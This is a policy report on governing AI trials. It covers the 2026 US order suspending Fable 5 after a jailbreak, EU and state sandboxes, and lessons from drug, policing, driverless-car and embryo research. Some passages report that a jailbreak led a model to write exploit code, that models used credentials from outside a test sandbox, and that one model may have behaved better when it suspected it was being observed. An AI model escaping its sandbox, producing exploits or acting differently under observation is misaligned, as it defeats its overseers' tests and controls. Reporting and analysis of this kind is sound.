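Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could reproduce that demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that developers could hardly release anything if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

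Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk beyond those that other public models present. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. The National reported that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns about its actions.

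Officials described the decision differently. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

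There is a reasonable case for acting before the evidence is complete, since nobody could undo break-ins carried out with the full abilities of Mythos 5. But this argument holds only if the model offers attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. The public evidence suggests that this jailbreak didn't, and the government hasn't published its assessment.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the order's controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

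In return, Anthropic had to agree to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A letter about two models therefore led to conditions on models that didn't exist yet, with no published rule for other developers to consult.

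Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said the classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often, so the change also burdened users worldwide. Federal researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought both were extremely strong.

If the water trial had been using Fable 5, all 30 utilities would have lost the model for 18 days, more than a fifth of their twelve weeks. A utility partway through checking a flaw would have had to finish without the model. The organisers can't prevent such an order, but they can decide beforehand who keeps the unfinished findings, who completes the urgent repairs, and whether to extend the trial by the time lost.

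### Twenty customers and no legal order

The government used no legal power to limit GPT-5.6. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House made a request, whereas the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The government and OpenAI reportedly considered the model about as capable as Mythos, although OpenAI said it did not cross the company's risk threshold.

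From 26 June, the roughly 20 approved customers could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT. OpenAI's usage policy still applied, and the government wasn't known to have added to it. The preview ended in early July, after federal testing.

Altman accepted the testing but not the selection, writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as TechCentral reported. His objection has force because officials who choose between two hospitals or two security firms give one of them a commercial advantage, whereas officials who test a model can compare the results with a standard. OpenAI also said in its announcement that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks.

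OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It may also have been influenced by what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process in Trump's order. That threat makes the review voluntary only in a limited sense.

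Critics of these interventions often wanted the government to have more formal power. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that favours AI safety rules, thought recalling a dangerous model was appropriate but called the Fable 5 episode "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy in private letters to single companies. Kessler told a Republican critic that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

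The government's informal approach is faster than legislation and easier to reverse, which is useful when models improve every few months. But like one of Kaplow's standards, it is defined only after the fact. Anthropic didn't learn that a narrow jailbreak could close down a product until one had, and the organisers of the next trial still can't tell how serious a jailbreak has to be to do the same. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. If officials adopted something like this, a developer could at least predict which reports would prompt the government to act.

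### A framework that outsiders could not read

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and showed it to selected companies. By 10 September it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller companies and developers of open-source models were generally left out of the previews. Officials could publish whom a company should contact and when it can expect an answer, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers can't train models to do badly on them.

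The government then turned to promises from the companies, and on 29 September six of them signed a one-page voluntary accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a lighter approach than the June order. The accord deals with how models behave, and the companies promised to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems, and let outside auditors check. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

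The federal centre that tested the models in June has become harder for outsiders to assess. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre money and influence. It has no permanent leader, receives about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and has stopped publishing its research. If it clears a model for wider release, outsiders will have little beyond the centre's word to rely on.

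Testing bodies are weak outside the United States too. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

### Europe's list of forbidden practices

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a more legalistic approach. Article 5 contains a list of practices that nobody may carry out, and the bans have applied since February 2025. They cover:

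- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
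- using biometric data to deduce sensitive facts such as someone's religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with a few exceptions.

The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

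Lawmakers wrote the exceptions to Article 5's bans into the article itself, and a police force can't widen them by calling its project a pilot. Police may use live identification, for example, to search for a kidnapping victim or to prevent an imminent threat to life. They normally need permission beforehand from a court or an independent authority, but in an urgent case they may start first and must ask for permission within 24 hours.

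The EU AI Act's list of banned uses is slow to change. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review it every year, but adding or removing a ban requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments to pass a new law, so no regulator could loosen a ban during a twelve-week trial. The Commission can, without a new law, amend a separate list of "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, which are legal but come with extra duties.

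But the list would do little for the water trial, because it doesn't mention hacking or biological weapons. The Act handles those mainly through duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have settled Anthropic's argument with the Pentagon even if the argument had happened in Europe.

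### What a European trial may relax

A company can test a high-risk system in the EU before the system meets all the usual requirements. One route is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, where the company agrees on a plan with a national authority. The authority supervises the test, gives advice, and writes a report at the end. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. Article 58 limits participation to a period that suits the project, though the authority may extend that period.

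Article 59 lets a company in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The company must be building a system of substantial public interest, in a field such as health, transport or energy, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be good enough for the work. The company must keep the data isolated, must not use it to make decisions that affect the people it came from, and must delete it afterwards.

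Article 60 provides the other route, a test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority. In the text adopted in 2024, the plan usually counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months, and the company may extend it once by up to another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.

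Under Article 61, the people on whom the company tests the system must give informed consent. They must know the test's purpose, its likely length, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police tests don't require consent where asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must not harm the person and the police must delete the data. Every prediction or decision must be reversible. A welfare agency testing a model on real claims would therefore need each claimant's consent and a way to restore any benefit that the model wrongly stopped.

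Authorities can inspect a real-world test without warning, and can suspend it, end it or require changes. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it has. This is a legal stopping rule, although what counts as serious is open to some dispute.

The prohibitions still apply during a trial. Article 60 expressly leaves Article 5 in force, and nothing in the sandbox rules lets an authority waive it. The promise not to fine a company that follows its plan in good faith is broad enough that a company might escape a fine if it received mistaken advice about a borderline case. But this protection wouldn't permit anyone to plan a forbidden test.

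These relaxations are less valuable for now because the 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and a company has little reason to seek relief from a duty that doesn't apply yet. The amendments did not postpone the prohibitions.

Most of this would not apply to the water trial either, if it took place in Europe. The Act treats safety components of a water supply as high-risk, but a recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a model that looks for flaws probably falls outside the category. If the organisers let the model adjust pumps, it would probably fall inside, which would be a legal reason to keep the ban on adjusting them.

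### Who may waive what in American pilots

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect someone's benefits or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency may run a pilot without meeting all of them if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and, where possible, let the people affected choose whether to take part.

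The memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot, and the phrase "where practicable" leaves the agency a lot of discretion. The officer who certifies a pilot works for the agency that wants to run it, and may be responsible for promoting AI there. In the water trial, an outside safety officer is supposed to prevent this conflict of interest. The certifying officer can waive the minimum practices but not other laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination.

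Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created a sandbox run by the state's Department of Information Resources. A company may test a system there for up to 36 months without some of the licences and approvals it would normally need, and the department can extend this period for good cause. The state can't punish the company for breaking a waived rule, but the Act's own prohibitions can't be waived, including those on systems designed to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material. Participants must report every three months, and the state can remove any that pose an undue risk to the public.

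Utah negotiates more of the terms individually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, signs agreements that can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a breach before any penalty. An agreement lasts up to twelve months and can be extended once for the same length of time. It sets limits on the trial, such as how many people may use the system. The company must obey every law that the agreement doesn't expressly change.

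A Utah pilot that began around the start of 2026 shows how detailed such terms can be. The state allowed the company Doctronic to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could work more independently, and the pilot excluded drugs that people often abuse, such as strong painkillers. Supervision could change as evidence came in, while the exclusion protected against abuse, a risk that could not be assessed from 250 successful renewals of blood pressure tablets.

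Texas's approach gives bystanders more certainty, since they can read in advance what no participant may do. Utah's approach can fit a new product much better, but it depends on the officials who negotiate it. Neither state can waive federal law, so a Texas or Utah sandbox would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June.

### What sandboxes have found so far

Regulators have been more successful at clarifying the law than at measuring whether sandboxes prevent harm. Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021 that offers advice but no exemptions. One participant, the country's welfare agency, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The project concluded that the agency probably had a legal basis for using such predictions to support its staff, but that its basis for training the system on the records of people who had already returned to work was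 much less clear. It is useful to identify that problem before building a national system, and the authority did so without relaxing any rules.

The better statistical evidence comes from finance. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016, and found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining than comparable firms did. Investors may have valued the regulator's attention or the legal certainty. The study measured funding, so it can't show whether customers were safer. Harm from a failed fintech app is also easier to compensate for than harm from a leaked exploit. To get better evidence about AI trials, a government could ask every participant to record the same few things, including breaches, near misses and requests to loosen a limit.

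### Fixed and adjustable rules

The schemes differ most in whether anyone can change the limits during a trial.

| Scheme | Fixed during the trial | Adjustable, and by whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review, June 2026 order | No purposes prohibited; no compulsory licence | The choice of trusted partners, by the developer and the government | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model |
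| Commerce Department order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing that the department could not change | The approved organisations and the licence requirement, by the Commerce Secretary | Lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | No published legal limits specific to the preview | The list of customers, by the government and OpenAI | Ended in early July |
| EU regulatory sandbox | Article 5 prohibitions; liability for damage | The test plan and its safeguards, by the company and the national authority | Whatever suits the project; extendable |
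| EU real-world test outside a sandbox | Article 5 prohibitions; consent, except in some police tests; reversible decisions | The test plan, by the authority or with its approval | Six months, plus six |
| US federal agency pilot | Other federal laws | The minimum practices for high-impact AI, by the agency's chief AI officer | "Limited", with no number |
| Texas sandbox | The state Act's prohibitions; federal law | Other state licences and rules, by the Department of Information Resources with any agency concerned | 36 months; extendable |
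| Utah agreement | Federal law; every state law the agreement does not change | Penalties, time to correct breaches and the size of the trial, by the state's AI office and the company | Twelve months, plus twelve |

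## How do medicine, policing, driverless cars and embryo research limit their trials?

Most schemes for AI trials are too new for anyone to know how well their limits work. Drug researchers, police forces, car companies and embryologists have run risky trials for longer, and in each field at least one episode has seriously tested the limits.

Drug trials have three advantages that an AI pilot may lack. They have a defined endpoint, which is a result the researchers have promised to measure, such as heart attacks within five years. The drug stays the same throughout the trial. And people who don't work for the manufacturer can stop the trial. The other fields often limit their trials without one or more of these advantages, so they are useful comparisons too.

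### Why drug researchers write the stopping rule first

Before a drug trial, researchers write a protocol that sets out who may take part, what dose they get, what the researchers will measure and when the trial should stop. In the United States, the sponsor, usually the manufacturer, submits the protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An institutional review board, a committee that protects participants, also has to approve it. Large trials often have a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results as they come in. The people running the trial normally can't see which group is doing better.

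The monitoring board needs its stopping rules beforehand because checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers use the usual 5% test, which gives a false positive one time in 20. If they check the results five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first statistically significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. With ten checks, it reaches 19%.

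The water trial has four reviews. If its organisers ran such a test at each review and declared success the first time the model seemed to help, a useless model would have about a 13% chance of passing.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed what became a standard remedy, which is to demand overwhelming evidence early and less later. For five equally spaced looks, their boundaries are:

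| Look | Share of the data collected | Test statistic needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The test statistic is the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors. At look k, it must reach 2.04 × √(5/k). These boundaries keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, and the last test is only slightly stricter than it would be without the early looks. But the 5% limit holds only if researchers choose the boundaries before they see any results.

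The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, used such a rule. One of its trials gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either combined hormone pills or a placebo, and researchers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. The stopping rules required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the monitoring board found that the evidence of increased breast cancer had crossed the stopping boundary and that the overall harms exceeded the benefits. It recommended stopping the trial, and the government institute that funded it stopped it in July.

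The extra risk was about eight cases of breast cancer per 10,000 women per year. Many doctors were already prescribing the pills, partly because they believed the pills protected the heart, so without a boundary the board could easily have waited for more data. The board let a parallel trial continue because that trial tested a different treatment, oestrogen alone.

### Changing a protocol

Section 312.30 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs changes to an American drug trial once it has begun. Before making a change that needs prior approval, the sponsor must submit it to the FDA and get the review board's approval, in either order. But researchers may at once make a change intended to remove "an apparent immediate hazard" to participants, and notify the FDA and the board afterwards.

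UCSF's *Protocol Amendments* requires an amendment for raising the dose beyond the protocol, dropping a test that monitors safety, or even adding such a test. The exception therefore depends on urgency, and a researcher who only wants to be more careful must still follow the usual procedure. According to UW–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects*, the university expects emergency changes to be rare. Its researchers must report one within 14 business days, or five if the trial concerns a device, and explain why it could not wait.

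Researchers also have to tell participants about new risks. If they learn of a risk that belongs in the consent form, guidance from HHS, the US health department, bars them from enrolling anyone new until they have revised the form.

Organisers of an AI pilot can adopt several of these features. They can write the stopping rule in advance, require less evidence to stop than to expand, and give the results to someone with no stake in continuing. They should be careful about copying the monitoring board's formal powers, because such boards usually only recommend and the sponsor decides, although the FDA can order a halt and the review board can withdraw its approval. The safety officer in the water trial has more authority, because the trial can't resume after a halt without that officer's written acceptance.

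The statistical boundaries work poorly for AI pilots. They need a defined endpoint and enough events to count, but the worst events in a pilot should be too rare for statistical analysis. If the organisers waited until break-ins at suppliers were statistically significant, they would have allowed several. The water trial's stopping rule avoids this by applying after a single attempt.

A general-purpose model can change during a pilot. If the developer replaces it in week five, the results from the first four weeks describe a different model. Drug researchers need approval before they raise the dose, and pilot organisers could likewise require approval before a stronger model is introduced.

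### Testing without saying on whom

The leading British case on a police trial is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in May 2017. Officers mounted cameras on vehicles or poles, and software compared passing faces with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. Over about 50 deployments, the software may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

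The police could put no more than 2,000 images on a watchlist, and the rate of false alerts was not supposed to exceed 1 in 1,000. The software immediately deleted faces that matched nobody, and an officer checked each possible match before anyone acted on it. On the shopping street, the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. A lower court found the legal framework sufficient and ruled for the police.

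The Court of Appeal disagreed because none of these limits determined whom the police could look for, or where. One police document allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, while another omitted that category. The police explained their choice of locations by writing that "as we are testing the technology" they had used it at all types of events, from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this description of past use did not limit what the police might do next.

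Bridges lost his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. The judges thought the intrusion on him was negligible, and they refused to give it more weight by multiplying it by the number of other people scanned. The Court of Appeal still declared the use unlawful, both on the two days and on an ongoing basis, but it left the police free to write better policies. Published local rules could be enough, and the court avoided dictating most of their content.

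*R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* (Tomlinson, 2020) explains that the police had also failed to carry out a proper data protection assessment or comply with their equality duty. They had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. The manufacturer treated its training data as confidential, but the court held that this didn't relieve the police of their own duty to check.

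The ruling is most useful for a trial inside a public agency. Even in a test, a welfare office that uses a model on real claims should publish rules on whose files the model may read and which decisions it may influence. The office also can't leave all the checks for bias to the developer.

But face-matching software does one job, so rules about who and where cover most of what the police might do with it. A general-purpose model that an office bought to summarise claims could also be used to guess which claimants are lying, so the office would have to specify the permitted tasks as well. Private developers have more freedom than the police because the ruling rests on duties that bind public authorities. Courts also act more slowly than a monitoring board. Almost 32 months passed between the first deployment challenged in Bridges and the judgment, far longer than a twelve-week trial would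 last.

### Driverless cars have to earn the next stage

California requires companies to introduce driverless vehicles in stages, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can send them back to an earlier stage. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current rules, adopted on 28 April. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the new rules don't change the separate requirements that the state's Public Utilities Commission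 sets for robotaxi companies.

The mileage requirement can expose common faults, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones. If a company's cars drive 50,000 miles without killing anyone, the company can rule out only a death rate above about one per 17,000 miles, with 95% confidence. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles. The company has to make up for the missing evidence with argument in its safety case, so the regulator needs a way to respond when the argument turns out to be wrong.

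In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco. In August California's utilities commission let Cruise charge for rides at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

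On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It still let the company test with safety drivers, so Cruise was effectively back at the first stage.

The DMV cited misrepresentation as well as danger. It said the crash video Cruise showed officials ended at the first stop, before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging. On any of these accounts, the regulator had to rely on the company's records and candour, as the organisers of an AI pilot often would.

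The 2026 rules give the DMV more options short of suspension. It previously asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it can now order limits on fleet size, location, speed or the weather in which cars operate. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars even if no company has broken a rule, and companies then have two minutes from receiving the message to direct their fleets to leave. In the water trial, a town's emergency managers could have a similar power to order the model off a utility's network during a flood, without first proving that it had done anything wrong.

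A pilot can copy these stages fairly closely. The utilities could start with isolated test controllers and a human approving each action, and return to that arrangement after a serious incident. Driverless cars are also a better precedent than drugs for a product that changes, because companies keep updating the cars' software. After the October crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

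AI pilots have no good equivalent of a test mile, however. Test miles differ, but they all involve driving, whereas a thousand requests to summarise a report provide almost no information about how a model will handle one request to write an exploit. Geographical limits are also less useful, because an exploit written during a test in one town works just as well in another. The largest difference is that a driverless car needs a permit in California, while the federal review of frontier models is officially voluntary, so organisers would have to use contracts to create a power equivalent to the permit regulator's.

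### Fourteen days

Embryo research has a time limit that applies regardless of how well an experiment is going. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo for research beyond 14 days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990 and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, the limit is 14 days from fertilisation or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The HFEA licenses research projects but can't permit any of them to exceed the limit.

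The primitive streak appears when the embryo begins to form its main layers of cells. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that by then an embryo can no longer split into twins, so in that sense it has become one individual. People who disagree about when an embryo acquires moral status can still agree on the date. Warnock wanted a limit that was easy to enforce and said that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

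For about 30 years the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days. Laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, even though longer studies might help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. The rule's survival over those 30 years is weak evidence that it will last now that scientists have a reason to want it changed.

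The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories in many countries, was the first major body to relax the 14-day limit. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* recounts that in 2021 the society took growing embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities. Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reported that the society proposed considering each study individually, with several phases of review, instead of setting a new limit. This replaced a rule with a standard, but only in the guidelines. British law didn't change, so British scientists still have to stop at 14 days.

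The HFEA has also recommended extending the limit on embryo research to 28 days, which would still be a fixed number of days that anyone can count. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported that the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a conference in 2024. In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson said that scientific possibility isn't a sufficient reason to change the law, but does require people to ask whether they should.

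The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a review of Britain's 14-day rule on embryo research in early 2025 and planned to finish it in autumn 2026. Its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced that more than 100 members of the public would learn about the rule and discuss possible changes. This process is very long compared with a software release, but it gives people outside the laboratory a say in the research.

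The Netherlands recently loosened a different limit but kept this one. On 10 November 2026 its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too old to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. Scientists still may not keep the embryos beyond 14 days or implant them, and the law doesn't legalise heritable genetic changes. Opponents objected to creating human life in order to destroy it, and feared that "designer babies" would follow. The limits that stayed in place may have reassured enough senators to decide such a close vote.

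The 14-day rule also doesn't cover embryo models, which fall outside the existing British framework. These are structures that scientists can now grow from stem cells to imitate early embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics opposes simply classifying them as embryos in law, because a similar legal interpretation effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants a ban on implanting them in a person or animal for reproduction, and a regulatory sandbox to work out the other rules.

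An AI pilot could adopt this combination of a few absolute limits and supervised flexibility. It needs no endpoint, because the limits apply whatever the results show, and an outside regulator can enforce them without judging whether the research is going well. But AI developers have no equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research. Human embryos develop on roughly the same timetable, so an embryo's age is a fairly good guide to its development, while a score on a hacking test is a much poorer guide to what a model can do to a real network.

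The 1990 Act dealt with a milder version of this problem by naming both a time limit and the stage of development it stood for. The water trial could likewise end after twelve weeks or as soon as the model enters a machine outside the signed lists for a second time, whichever comes first. Its limits should also apply to any replacement model and any agent built on it. Otherwise, a new version could fall outside them, much as embryo models fell outside the 14-day rule.

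## Can limits be changed while a trial is running?

Even if the water trial's limits cover any replacement model, the organisers still have to decide whether the developer may replace the model in week five, and who has to agree. They face the same decision about changing the limits, because twelve weeks of use will probably show that some are too strict and others unclear. Forbidding any changes until the end would waste much of what the organisers learn during the trial, but if the developer may revise the limits whenever it likes, neither the utilities nor their customers can rely on them.

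### Five changes that look alike

A developer can call almost any change an "update to the terms", but the phrase covers at least five kinds of change, which need different procedures.

Tightening a limit can prevent irreversible harm, so there is often a good reason to do it quickly. But participants may have built their work around the old limit. For example, from 15 December Anthropic will no longer let organisations with Defense Access use API keys, which let a program call the model without anyone logging in. Until then, it accepts keys that expire within seven days. The change will make stolen keys useless, but a hospital whose security tools rely on keys has to rebuild those tools by that date or lose access.

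Loosening a limit so that it forbids less is the natural response when it keeps blocking harmless work. The main drawback is that the people who ask for a looser limit usually benefit from it.

Clarifying a limit means stating what it already forbids. This takes little effort and helps engineers at 30 utilities apply the limit the same way, but it is also the easiest way to disguise a loosening. If the safety officer announces that a temporary wireless link doesn't count as a "network connection", the limit is weaker even though its text hasn't changed. A reasonable test is whether a careful reader would have thought the request was forbidden before the announcement. If so, allowing it loosens the limit.

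Outsiders often can't apply that test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust. From that drop alone, outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers mistake fewer harmless requests for dangerous ones, which would mean Anthropic is applying the same limit more accurately, or now pass requests they used to block on purpose, which would mean it has loosened the limit.

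Admitting new users to a trial applies the same limits to more people. The benefits can be large. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Booz Allen, a consulting firm in Anthropic's pilot, said that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability confined to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". But if the water trial grew from 30 utilities to 60, the reviewers would have twice as many alarms to check, and later applicants might be vetted less carefully than the first.

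Replacing the model can matter more than other changes to a pilot, even if the wording of the rules stays the same. Refusing a replacement isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A pilot that had frozen its model in June would have kept Mythos 5, which did this about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2.

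But Mythos 5.2 was also much better at finding flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, so a rule that lets the model "examine listed machines" now permits something more powerful. Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models, except its sibling Fable 5.2, that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and some of the improvement in the sandbox could be because the model behaved better when it suspected it was being observed.

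In October Anthropic announced that its access tiers would include "new models moving forward". Organisations therefore don't have to reapply every few months, but Anthropic's approval for one model largely carries over to models that nobody had tested at the time.

### How a limit wears away

Suppose the developer alone decides whether to loosen a particular limit, and there is a 15% chance that it does so at each of the water trial's four reviews. The chance that the limit stays in place through all four is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. That leaves a 48% chance that it is loosened at some point, even though loosening was unlikely at any one review.

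Suppose an independent second approver also has to agree, and does so half the time. The chance that the limit is loosened at each review drops to 7.5%, and the chance that it is loosened at least once in four reviews drops to 1 − 0.925⁴, or 27%.

An approver is independent if their answer doesn't depend on whatever made the developer ask to change a limit. This is hard to achieve because developers tend to ask when a large customer is complaining or a rival has just launched something similar. If the approver is a colleague, or a consultant who hopes for more work, the same pressure will affect their answer. An approver who would normally refuse half of all requests might then accept 90% of those they receive.

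| Who has to agree | Chance that the limit falls |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 48% |
| An independent approver who agrees half the time | 27% |
| The same approver, if the developer repeats a refused request at every later review | 38% |
| An approver under the same pressures, who agrees 90% of the time | 44% |

Repeated requests from the developer are nearly as damaging as shared pressure. If the developer could ask only once during the whole trial, the independent approver would keep the figure down to 24%.

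A trial also has more than one limit. If it had five, and dropping one didn't affect the chance of dropping the others, at least one would be dropped 96% of the time if the developer decided alone, and 79% of the time with the independent approver.

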